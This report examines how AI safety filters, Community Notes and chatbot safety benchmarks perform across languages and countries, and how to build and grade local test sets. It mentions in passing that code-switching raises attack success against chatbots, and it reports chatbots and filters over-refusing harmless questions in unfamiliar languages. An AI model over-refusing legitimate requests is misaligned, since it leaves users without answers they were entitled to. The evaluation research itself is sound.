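Platforms use automated filters because people can't read every post. A filter scores each post for how likely it is to be harmful, and the platform removes posts that score above some threshold or sends them to a reviewer. To test how well publicly available filters work, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where most people tweet in English. Three people labelled each tweet.

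The team scored the detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above harmless ones. Averaged across languages and models, the score was 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of constructed test sentences), 40% on the usual academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random sample. The detectors often mistook ordinary swearing for hatred, and swearing was far more common. A detector's score on a standard test set therefore does not hold for real posts, even within one country.

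The best detector scored higher on tweets from India (42.9%) and Nigeria (30.9%) than on tweets from the United States (12.3%), even though most of the English training data comes from the United States. It scored lowest on tweets from Kenya (9.1%).

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that performance depends on whether researchers have studied the kinds of hatred that are common in a country. In India, 41% of hateful tweets attacked a religion, and Indian datasets cover religious hatred fairly well. In the United States, much of the hatred was political, and American datasets contain little of that. Across the 12 samples, performance correlated strongly (0.76) with the match between the groups that datasets cover and the groups that people actually attack. It did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

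Part of the difference in scores between countries comes from how the score is calculated. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score about the same as the share of tweets that are hateful, which was 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya. The Kenyan sample also contained just 31 hateful tweets, so its score is very uncertain. But the rarity of hateful posts in Kenya also makes moderation harder in practice, because moderators have to search through more harmless posts to find each hateful one.

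The study also estimated how much human review would make up for weak detectors. If people review the 1% of tweets that the detector ranks as most suspicious, they find only 20–40% of the hatred in most languages and countries. If they review 10%, they find 70–90% in most cases, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, 10% would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day. So with the same detector, *m* could be 0.7 or 0.2 depending on how many reviewers a platform hires. Platforms also have private detectors and user reports, which may lower *m* further.

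### One population, four languages

Filters can fail for part of a population while working for the rest. Singapore has four official languages, and many people there speak Singlish, a mixture of English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a test called RabakBench from 1,341 Singlish texts and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They ran 13 filters on all four versions. Companies use filters like these to check chatbots' inputs and outputs, so a weak filter can raise *a* as well as *m*.

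Chua and colleagues report results as F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Recall, *R*, is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter that flags one of 100 harmful texts, and no harmless ones, has perfect precision but 1% recall, so its F1 is about 2%.

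WildGuard, a filter with downloadable weights, had F1 scores of 78.89% on Singlish, 68.82% on Chinese, 39.04% on Malay and 2.32% on Tamil. Its average on standard English tests had been 86.1%, which was a reasonable guide to its performance on Singlish but not at all to its performance on Tamil. The F1 scores imply that the filter caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil texts, compared with at least 65% of the harmful Singlish texts.

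Qwen3Guard, a newer filter, scored 79.04% on Singlish and 83.26% on Tamil, and LlamaGuard 4 also did better on Tamil than on Singlish. WildGuard's failure on the Tamil texts therefore comes from the filter, not from Tamil itself. Someone who knows only that a product "has a safety filter" can't tell which of these results to expect.

The high scores deserve more caution than the low ones. In RabakBench, 76.6% of the texts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than the average of any filter tested. Such a filter would be useless on a real platform, where very few posts are harmful. Many filters flagged too much, treating the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track", a common expression of frustration, as a sign of suicide risk.

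RabakBench has other limits. Language models generated some of the texts specifically to fool five existing filters, and a human reviewer discarded the unsuitable ones. The labels came from a majority vote of three language models. The Tamil texts are translations, so they may differ from what Tamil speakers would write. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a later test for Southeast Asia, points out that RabakBench draws on online forums and so mostly reflects how people talk to each other, not to chatbots. This makes it a weaker test of chatbots but suits it to testing moderation. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks and gave RabakBench the joint highest score for design.

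### What a missed post costs

Suppose a chatbot behaves the same way in two countries, and people in each country post 1,000 of its harmful answers. If filters catch 90% of the answers in the first country and 30% in the second, 100 stay up in the first and 700 in the second.

Damage depends on the harmful posts that filters miss. The filters miss 10% of these posts in the first country and 70% in the second, a sevenfold difference, although the catch rate is only three times as high in the first. For the same reason, small improvements to a good filter can matter a lot. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of harmful posts that stay up, while raising it from 30% to 35% reduces that number by only a fourteenth.

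The calculation assumes that the platform can see the posts. WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so the company can't read them. For most forwarded rumours, *m* therefore stays close to one however many moderators the company employs. In a country where people get much of their news through WhatsApp, better filters on Facebook would reduce only part of the harm.

Platforms also review adverts before anyone sees them. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes a test by the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove before Kenya's 2022 elections, in which Facebook approved Swahili adverts that called for ethnic violence and beheadings. Olofsson blames a system optimised for English. The approvals show that the review failed, but only a comparison with the same adverts in English could show that language was the reason.

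### Would Community Notes work elsewhere?

Safeguards, like test results, may not transfer to other countries. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system in which users write notes adding context to posts. It later asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out when expanding the system. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* is one of the most detailed attempts to judge whether a safeguard from one country would work in others.

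Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful or not helpful. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The algorithm, which Meta took from X, identifies who usually disagrees from past ratings alone, without data on contributors' politics. It assumes that people in a country divide mainly along one line, such as left and right.

This can go wrong if two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority. The algorithm would treat their agreement as a sign of quality and could publish a hateful note. This might well have happened in Myanmar in 2017, when many people who disagreed about politics were hostile to the Rohingya.

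The Board sets out seven conditions that Meta should check in each country:

| Condition in the country | Why notes may fail or do harm | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive government, weak civil society | contributors risk retaliation if someone identifies them | leave out until Meta proves that it can protect them |
| High-risk election | misleading notes may appear, or accurate ones come too late | do not introduce before or during major elections if safeguards are inadequate |
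| Crisis or long conflict | armed groups may manipulate ratings, and delays cost more | do not introduce |
| History of organised disinformation | networks of accounts can fake agreement | leave out at first |
| Languages Meta can't support | some groups can't write or rate notes | delay |
| Divisions along several lines | agreement between majorities may harm minorities | extreme caution, test in more familiar settings first |
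| Poor or interrupted internet access | contributors don't represent the public | leave out |

The Board gives more weight to conditions that could make the notes themselves harmful, such as by exposing a contributor to the police, than to conditions that would only keep the notes from stopping a false claim. It also warns that several moderate problems can together be a reason to leave a country out. It suggests measuring these conditions with existing sources such as Freedom House's ratings and the V-Dem project's data on democracy.

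The evidence behind the advice comes mostly from X. One study found that X published 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Meta had reported publishing about 6%. During the 2024 riots that followed the killings in Southport, England, five accounts that had spread false information posted 1,060 times at the height of the unrest, and only one of those posts received a note. Another study suggests that 5–20% of raters acting in bad faith can suppress accurate notes.

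Community Notes would therefore probably leave *m* high during a crisis even in a country that meets all seven conditions. The Board did not evaluate how well the system works in the United States, because Meta gave it only summary figures, in confidence. The Board can therefore identify reasons why the safeguard might not work as well in other countries, but there is no published American result to compare them with. Meta's research in preparation for the American launch covered only the United States. The Board asks Meta to test the system in each market before launching it there and to publish the results.

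Contributors on X often cite professional fact-checkers in their notes, so notes are likely to be worse in places with few fact-checkers and little independent news. False claims often do more damage in these places because nobody corrects them. If Meta cut its funding for fact-checkers outside the United States, it could weaken the sources that notes rely on.

### Neglect or a lasting difference?

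Treating moderation capacity as a condition of a country may understate companies' responsibility. If Facebook lacked Burmese-speaking reviewers because it had not hired them, the cause was the company's budget, not conditions in Myanmar, and a larger budget could have fixed it. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, blames companies' neglect of markets they consider marginal to their profits.

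Much of the evidence supports this objection. YouTube and X both have moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, but relative to English, these languages do far better on YouTube than on X. Qwen3Guard handles Tamil well, while WildGuard can't. In the *HateDay* study's results for Nigeria, a detector built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, while Google's widely used Perspective API scored 8.6%. The local detector had an advantage because the study's labelling rules drew partly on the ones used to train it. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a fairly modest local effort can improve detection.

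*Think Outside the Data* (2025) agrees that companies invest too little in less profitable markets, but argues that more data alone would not be enough. Language models and the tools that prepare text for them work better for English than for languages that have complex word forms or whose speakers mix several languages in a sentence. The *HateDay* results also suggest that a platform would gain more from finding out whom people attack in a given country than from buying a larger set of labelled posts.

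Some of the Oversight Board's conditions are also outside a company's control. Meta can hire Amharic speakers and protect its contributors' data, but it can't create a free press for those contributors to cite or stop a government from shutting down the internet. A large budget would narrow the gap in *m* between countries but not close it.

For someone applying a harm evaluation to another country, the cause of a gap in moderation matters less than how long it is likely to last. Poor moderation does the same damage whether it comes from neglect or from a hard technical problem, so a risk assessment has to use the moderation capacity that exists at release. But a company can close a gap due to neglect within a year by hiring staff or changing its filter, and can open one just as quickly by cutting jobs. An estimate of *m* therefore needs to specify a date, platform and language, and a regulator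 could reasonably withhold approval until the company improves its moderation.

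## Writing test questions for each language and country

A test set measures *a*, the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful, but only for the questions its makers thought to include. Anyone making a test for another country has to decide which harms to ask about, what kind of language to use, and who should write the questions.

Mustafa and Wu, whose review of 37 benchmarks appeared in September 2026, offer the fullest picture of how teams make these choices. A benchmark is a fixed test set with a standard way of scoring it. Of the 37, 27 test safety and the other 10 test general language ability. The review gives each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points on nine dimensions:

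| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average of the 27 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Native data | most of the text originates in the language tested | 1.07 |
| Dialect and mixed speech | the test varies them systematically | 0.44 |
| Scarce text | the team has a method for coping with it | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | local design from the outset | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | categories come from the country itself | 0.81 |
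| Community validation | local people take part throughout | 0.78 |
| Separate results | full results and analysis for each language | 1.44 |
| Over-refusal | a measure of harmless content wrongly blocked | 0.93 |
| Practical use | a live service uses the benchmark | 0.78 |

These scores are rough. Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them from summaries of the papers. They gave the same score 51% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43. It was much higher for local harm categories (0.71) than for native data or dialect (both 0.21). Mustafa and Wu then clarified the definitions and corrected some scores, but did not measure agreement again. The review also doesn't show that benchmarks with higher scores predict harm better, which they acknowledge is an open question.

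### List the harms that matter locally

Most teams start from an existing list of harms, usually one written in the United States or Europe. This takes little effort and works well for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as instructions for making a bomb. But rumours differ between countries, and *HateDay* found that the groups people attack differ too.

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) keeps five general areas of risk and adds a sixth for Indonesia, based on earlier research and discussions with experts. This sixth area has seven categories: ethnic groups and cultural practices, disputed history, Indonesian people and organisations, misuse of the state ideology Pancasila to justify abuses, support for regional separatism, religion, and supernatural claims. Mustafa and Wu note that none of the seven appears in either of two widely used lists, those of the industry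 group MLCommons and Meta's Llama Guard.

Test writers can also base harm categories on local law. Choi and colleagues drew up 25 subcategories of harm for each country from its laws, institutions and online platforms. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) ties its Bengali categories to local statutes as well as cultural norms. Laws are public and specific, so outsiders can check why a category is on the list.

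However, some laws protect a government from its public. In *RTP-LX*, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues give the example of Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences. A chatbot that refused to discuss the monarchy at all would do well on a test based on that law, but Thai users would learn less from it about their own institutions. The Indonesian category on separatism raises a similar problem because it treats any support for separatism as harmful.

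*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) deals with this by judging answers to controversial questions from both a government and an opposition viewpoint. A simpler precaution is to write down whom each category protects. A category that protects only the government probably doesn't belong in a test of societal harm.

A missing category is hard to notice because no test question covers it. One check is to ask local journalists and fact-checkers for 20 or 30 examples of recent rumours and threats, and see whether each one fits a category. If several don't, the list of categories needs more work before anyone writes questions.

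### Choose the language varieties people use

Standard written language is the easiest to test because professional translators know it and its spelling is settled. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks use only standard written language. Only three make dialect or mixed speech central, and two of those, including RabakBench, come from Singapore. A language can also be written in more than one script. *BanglaShield* (2026) covers Bengali in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with another language.

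The evidence on how much mixing languages matters is mixed. Mustafa and Wu describe a test called CSRT, in which switching languages within a sentence made attacks on chatbots 46.7% more successful than attacks in English. But these were deliberate attacks, so they are better evidence of what a hostile user could do than of what happens when ordinary people mix languages.

The review also says that models gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in colloquial Indonesian and in three local languages than in formal Indonesian. Azmi and colleagues' own figures support this for some of the local languages, but much less for colloquial speech. They tested ten models with the same 500 prompts in each variety that a model supported. These are the percentages of unsafe answers from five of them:

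| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| SEA-LION | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | not tested |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | not tested |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | not tested |

Colloquial speech raised the rate in eight of the ten models, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points, made no difference in one, and lowered it in Sailor2. A result in formal Indonesian was therefore a fair guide to colloquial Indonesian for most models, but a poor guide to Sundanese for SahabatAI, even though its developers built it for Indonesia. The true gap for colloquial speech may be larger, because GPT-4o rewrote the formal prompts in colloquial style before native speakers corrected them, and the rewritten prompts may be closer to formal Indonesian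 than real slang is.

Safety training in one language variety can also make a model safer in others. After Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on safe answers in formal Indonesian only, its unsafe answers fell from 196 to 45 out of 500 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the improvement would probably be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

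A team with a limited budget could test the standard language fully and a smaller sample in each other variety. If the failure rates are close, it can stop there. It should start with the varieties spoken by the groups a rumour is most likely to harm, even if those groups are small.

People asked to write in dialect may not do so. For *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) asked 110 contributors to write prompts in standard Arabic, their own dialect and, where appropriate, English. Software classified 84% of the prompts as standard Arabic, and a manual check of 500 put the share at about 90%. Every contributor had a university degree, which may be part of the reason. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) avoided the problem by assigning regional teams to particular varieties, including Syrian, Egyptian, Moroccan and Algerian Arabic.

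### Translate, adapt or write from scratch

There are three ways to produce the questions. Translation keeps the original content. Adaptation, which specialists call transcreation, also changes names, places and idioms so that the question sounds local. Native authorship means writing the question from scratch in the language tested. Of the 37 benchmarks, 25 combine these methods, eight are entirely native, two are entirely translated, and language models generated the other two.

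The choice of method can change what a question tests. Suppose an English benchmark includes a request for a post telling people in Phoenix, Arizona, that they can vote by text message. A team wants to use this request in an invented country where people vote in person and get much of their news from forwarded messages.

| Method | Request to the chatbot | What a refusal would show |
|---|---|---|
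| Literal translation | a post telling people in Phoenix that they can vote by text message | the chatbot recognises an American falsehood in the local language |
| Adaptation | a WhatsApp message telling people in the country's second city that they can vote by text message | it recognises false voting instructions for this country |
| Native authorship | a voice message, in everyday mixed speech, telling neighbours that "the river people have their new cards" | it recognises a local accusation against a minority |

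In this country, "the river people" is a name for an ethnic minority, and everyone understands "new cards" to mean forged voter cards. The same rumour led to attacks before the last election. A chatbot could refuse the first two requests and still write the third message, because nothing in it looks dangerous to an outsider.

The literal translation may also be wrong. If the translator takes "text" to mean a document, the question becomes nonsense. A chatbot's harmless reply could then count as a safe answer and make the chatbot look safer than it is.

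*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common errors are in translated test questions. Google Translate or a language model first translates an English question, and a model checks whether the translation is accurate and still works as a safety test in the target culture. A model then rewrites the weak translations, and people review and correct the result. In samples of 500 questions, the full process reduced the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Ning and colleagues don't report how many of the errors would have changed a chatbot's answer, but a plain machine translation into Bengali is a poor basis for a test. Even after correction, a difference of a few points between the Bengali and Malay results could come from the remaining errors.

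Translation software can also fail on harmful material. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content for the SafetyBench benchmark and altered some of the rest. The team switched to Baidu's translator but still dropped the category of sensitive topics, because the appropriate answers to political questions differed between Chinese and English. The dropped questions may have been the most useful ones for studying societal harm.

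Adapting test questions to a country solves the problem of foreign names. Azmi and colleagues replaced "DeShawn" with "Slamet", and the American social security number with Indonesia's national identity number. They also replaced "Africans" with "Papuans" in questions about prejudice. That substitution works only if Indonesians hold the same prejudice about Papuans, which a local reader has to judge.

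But swapping names and institutions doesn't change which harms a test covers. If the source test has nothing about forged voter cards, the adapted version won't either. Mustafa and Wu make this criticism of CultureGuard, which replaced American social security numbers with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the Western categories. The method is still useful, since CultureGuard's filter performed 31% better than English-only safety models.

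Native authors can cover harms that no foreign list includes, but what they cover depends heavily on who they are. Of AraSafe's 110 contributors, 74 came from Egypt and 23 from Syria, and none came from Morocco or Iraq. Because contributors wrote about whatever interested them as well as set topics, only 22 of the 12,141 labelled prompts concern misinformation, so they would be of little use to a Moroccan election official.

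Collecting existing posts is faster than asking people to write new ones. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 15 African languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, it has about 75,000 items, assembled using culturally specific keywords and native-speaking annotators, but fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some languages. The items are posts from X, so *AfriHate*, like RabakBench, is better for testing filters than for testing chatbots.

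Ning and colleagues also gathered native text from forums and social media, then used two automatic filters to pick out the harmful part. A filter keeps only the text it detects as harmful, so it would probably discard the message about the river people.

Mustafa and Wu conclude that native tests consistently reveal weaknesses that translated tests miss, citing *LinguaSafe* and *IndoSafety*. Neither study tested the same model on translated and native versions of the same harm. Earlier research cited by Ning and colleagues supports the conclusion better, because it found that models produced more toxic output when given naturally occurring text than when given translated text.

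Adapted questions can also expose serious weaknesses. By Azmi and colleagues' counts, Sailor2 gave unsafe answers in formal Indonesian to 61% of the adapted misinformation questions (33 of 54), compared with 46% of the questions specific to Indonesia (57 of 123). The main reason to have local people write new questions is to cover harms for which there is no foreign question to adapt.

### Have local speakers check the questions

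The reviewers should be different people from the writers, and they need to judge more than grammar. Azmi and colleagues rated 100 translated questions separately for accuracy, fluency and cultural relevance. The questions from one of their two sources read badly, and those from the other were full of foreign references. These problems need different repairs, and a single quality score would not have distinguished them.

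Reviewers can also check whether translation has made a question more or less severe. *Aya Model* (2024) translated harmless English prompts into other languages, and automatic scoring rated about 5% more of them as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. Either the translations were harsher or the scoring software treated those languages differently. A native speaker could tell which by reading a few dozen of the translations.

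It helps to have two people label each question independently. The two experts who labelled AraSafe agreed 97% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful, and 82% of the time on its exact category. They disagreed, for example, about a question on treating a broken bone, which one labelled safe and the other labelled a request for non-expert medical advice.

Some disagreement among reviewers reflects unclear instructions, which the team can fix, but on political questions it may reflect a real division in the country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) points out that global benchmarks remove items on which regions disagree. A national test that removed items on which the country's ethnic groups or parties disagree would lose many of the questions most relevant to conflict. It would be better to recruit reviewers from each side, keep the disputed questions and report them separately.

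Teams should expect to discard many of the test questions they collect. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026), participants in a public competition submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other African languages. About a tenth entered the published benchmark. The 307 successful contributors came through a platform for data scientists, so the benchmark may reflect what technically skilled people try more than what ordinary voters ask.

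### Add harmless questions to detect over-refusal

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The test therefore also needs harmless requests, to measure over-refusal. Yet seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do not cover over-refusal, and only five measure it systematically.

*Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* describes 130 experimental runs on five models. Models trained only on examples of refusals refused almost everything. Models trained on a carefully tuned mixture of examples refused 90–93% of unsafe prompts, but also 14–23% of harmless ones.

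Filters block more harmless questions when the language is unfamiliar. One kind of filter blocks text that a language model rates as improbable, on the theory that attacks often look strange. Mustafa and Wu report that in the CSRT study, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed languages.

Without harmless questions in a test, a team can misjudge where a model works well. On Ning and colleagues' vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai, 7.0 in Arabic and 14.0 in English, so it looked much safer in Thai and Arabic. But it was also highly oversensitive to harmless questions in those two languages, so excessive caution may explain at least part of its lower scores.

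The harmless questions should resemble the harmful ones. *BanglaShield* takes its harmless examples from product reviews, which a filter can tell apart from dangerous requests by topic alone. A low rate of false alarms on product reviews is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would treat a worried voter's question. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, regional teams instead wrote harmless counterparts to their harmful prompts, in the same natural dialect.

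For the rumour about forged cards, the counterpart could be "My neighbour says the river people have new voter cards. Is it true, and who can check?" A chatbot should answer this and refer the user to the election commission. If it refuses because the question mentions an ethnic group and an election, the rumour goes uncorrected. Over-refusal can add to societal harm, particularly where people have few other places to ask.

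About 90% of AraSafe's prompts are harmless ones that people wrote on topics ranging from sport to religion. Ordinary questions like these can show how often a typical user would get an unnecessary refusal, while matched pairs show whether a chatbot can tell a dangerous request from a similar legitimate one.

### What the questions cost

Pay is the easiest cost to estimate. De Wynter and colleagues hired one professional per language to adapt their prompts, at $19 to $54 an hour depending on location and seniority. Three other people per language labelled the results, at $10 to $46.50 an hour.

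Suppose that each question takes ten minutes to adapt and that three people each spend two minutes labelling it. A set of 1,000 questions needs about 167 hours of adaptation and 100 hours of labelling, which would cost between roughly $4,200 and $13,700 per language at those rates. That is a small expense for a company that sells a chatbot in the country, but a large one for a small university department. The estimate leaves out recruitment, training and management, which can be the harder part. *AfriHate*, for example, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

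Writing local questions from scratch probably takes longer than adapting existing ones. De Wynter and colleagues had so much trouble finding suitable local prompts that they used other datasets to fill gaps in Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

Language models can reduce the work of writing questions. Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 questions about Indonesia by hand, used a model to generate more in the same style, and checked all of them manually, for a total of 1,042. They used the open model QwQ-32B because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked sensitive requests. Generating questions this way produces more examples of harms that people have already thought of, so people still have to list the local harms first.

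Looking only at safety research may make experienced question writers seem harder to find than they are. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten benchmarks of general language ability. A team that needs questions in Hausa could start with the people who built the general benchmarks.

### Keep a shared core and add a local part

The main objection to locally written tests is that nobody can compare the results across countries. If a chatbot fails 8% of the questions in one country and 4% in another, the first country's questions may just be harder. *Pluralis* also notes that local benchmarks use such different methods that they often fail to influence the development of leading models.

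Mustafa and Wu describe three Chinese-language tests of ChatGPT, in which 1.6%, 3.1% and 53% of prompts drew an unsafe response. The third test, FLAMES, was built around Chinese values, but it also used trickier prompts, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference was cultural.

A shared core of prompts solves much of this problem. For each language, *RTP-LX* has about 1,000 prompts adapted from the same English originals. Every language except English also has 50 to 100 local prompts, which had to relate to the culture, be hard to translate into English, and contain no openly toxic language. This made them harder for simple software to catch. A list of toxic words flagged about 24% of all the toxic prompts, but the rate was about eight percentage points lower for local prompts than for adapted ones.

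The Arabic safeguard test has a similar structure but a much larger local part. *Jais 2* (2026), which uses the test, describes about 2,700 general questions translated from Chinese into English and then into Arabic, and about 3,100 regional questions written by 22 native speakers.

The core allows comparisons between countries, and the local part helps a regulator decide whether the chatbot is acceptable in one of them. A combined average would be useless for both purposes. The local part can also be used to compare models fairly within a country, because every model answers the same questions. If the models rank in the same order on both parts, that is evidence that the core ranking transfers to that country. If they don't, a buyer there should give more weight to the local ranking.

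Even the core questions may not be equally difficult once they are adapted. Ning and colleagues told their adapters that a question could become more harmful than the original but never less. This rule stops adapters from softening the test, but it could also make chatbots look worse in other languages than in English. Easier questions can have the opposite effect. Mustafa and Wu cite a hate-speech competition in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with very little digital text, than in English, but the Bodo items were also the easiest. Reviewers in each country should therefore rate the severity of the core questions, so that evaluators don't mistake a difference in the questions for a difference in the chatbot.

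The local part also has to be large enough. If a chatbot passes all *n* questions, its true failure rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 13% for AraSafe's 22 misinformation prompts and 3–6% for the 50 to 100 local prompts in *RTP-LX*. To rule out a failure rate above 1% on local rumours, an election commission would need about 300 questions about them, and the chatbot would have to pass every one.

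## Scoring answers in many languages

A well-written question can still give a misleading result if someone grades the answer wrongly. Few people or models can grade equally well in ten languages. If graders miss more unsafe answers in one language than in another, the measured *a* will be too low in the first language, which may hide a real gap between the two.

### People and LLM judges

People who grade answers follow a rubric, a set of written rules about what counts as unsafe. A local reader can recognise a coded insult or notice that a polling date is wrong, but reading takes time. If five chatbots each answer 1,000 questions in each of ten languages, they produce 50,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, grading them all once would take nearly 1,700 hours.

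Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a verdict. In an early comparison in English, GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time. The evidence for other languages is much thinner. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Only one of those 33 combined the verdicts of several judges. According to the survey, LLM judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

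One way to test an LLM judge without human grades is to show it the same answer in several languages, since its verdict should not change. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges this way, translating 356 English answers from GPT-4o-mini into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Most judges were fairly consistent about the safety of answers on violence and crime, but less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance.

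On the advice questions, a judge called Command A gave the same safety verdict across languages almost 99% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09. A judge that calls nearly every answer safe will give matching verdicts even if it can't read the language, so the 99% is no evidence that Command A judges well. The low figure doesn't prove that it judges badly either, because, as the researchers note, this kind of correction is harsh when one label dominates.

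Judges also apply different standards, so the choice of judge partly determines which answers count as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice answers as unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient.

### How grading errors hide or create a gap

Two rates describe how accurate a judge is. The detection rate is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake.

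Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in language B. In English, 100 answers are truly unsafe. The judge catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 safe answers (18), so it flags 113 in total. In language B, 140 answers are truly unsafe, but the judge catches only 98 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 860 safe answers (about 17), so it flags 115 in total.

| | English | Language B |
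|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 10% | 14% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 11.3% | 11.5% |

The chatbot gives 40% more unsafe answers in language B, but the judge's figures make it look equally safe in both languages.

If a team knows the two rates, it can undo the error. The observed rate consists of the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

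*observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)*

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

*true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

For English, this is (11.3 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 10%. For language B, it is (11.5 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 14%. The formula dates from 1978 and has long been used to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

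To find the two rates, people have to grade a sample of the answers that the judge graded in each language. If the team used the English detection rate for language B, the corrected figure would be 10.2% and the gap would stay hidden. The overall rate of agreement is a poor substitute for the two rates, because in language B the judge and the people would agree on 94% of answers even though the judge misses three in ten unsafe answers.

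With such a judge, passing about 300 questions is also no longer enough to rule out a chatbot failure rate above 1%. If the judge catches only 70% of failures, a perfect score on 300 questions rules out only rates above about 1.4%. An election commission would need about 430 questions to rule out a rate above 1%.

The correction also has a margin of error, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate. If people grade 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers in each language, the formula gives about 10% ± 3.4 points for English and 14% ± 4.9 points for language B. The 4-point difference has a margin of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

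The margin of error grows quickly as the detection rate gets closer to the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out this problem. If the judge catches 30% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes five points in the result. A team with a judge that weak would do better to use a different one.

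Grading errors can also create a gap between languages. Suppose the chatbot is unsafe 10% of the time in both English and language B, and the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in both, but it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in English and 8% in language B. The judge would then flag 11.3% of all answers as unsafe in English and 16.7% in language B.

This possibility makes some published gaps hard to interpret. *Lost in Translation? A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) put 280 prompts to three models in English and five Indian languages. The judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated 4.7% of answers harmful in English, 22.0% in Gujarati and 21.1% in Kannada, but the study reports no human check of these ratings. If the English figure is right, wrongly flagging about 17% of harmless Kannada answers would be enough to produce the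 whole gap between English and Kannada. That error rate would be very high, so some of the gap is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

In the same study, 57% of the Kannada answers and 56% of the English answers were neither refusals nor harmful. The large number of such answers therefore probably has more to do with the two categories than with the languages, although Shukla and colleagues interpret it as a breakdown of safety specific to Indian languages.

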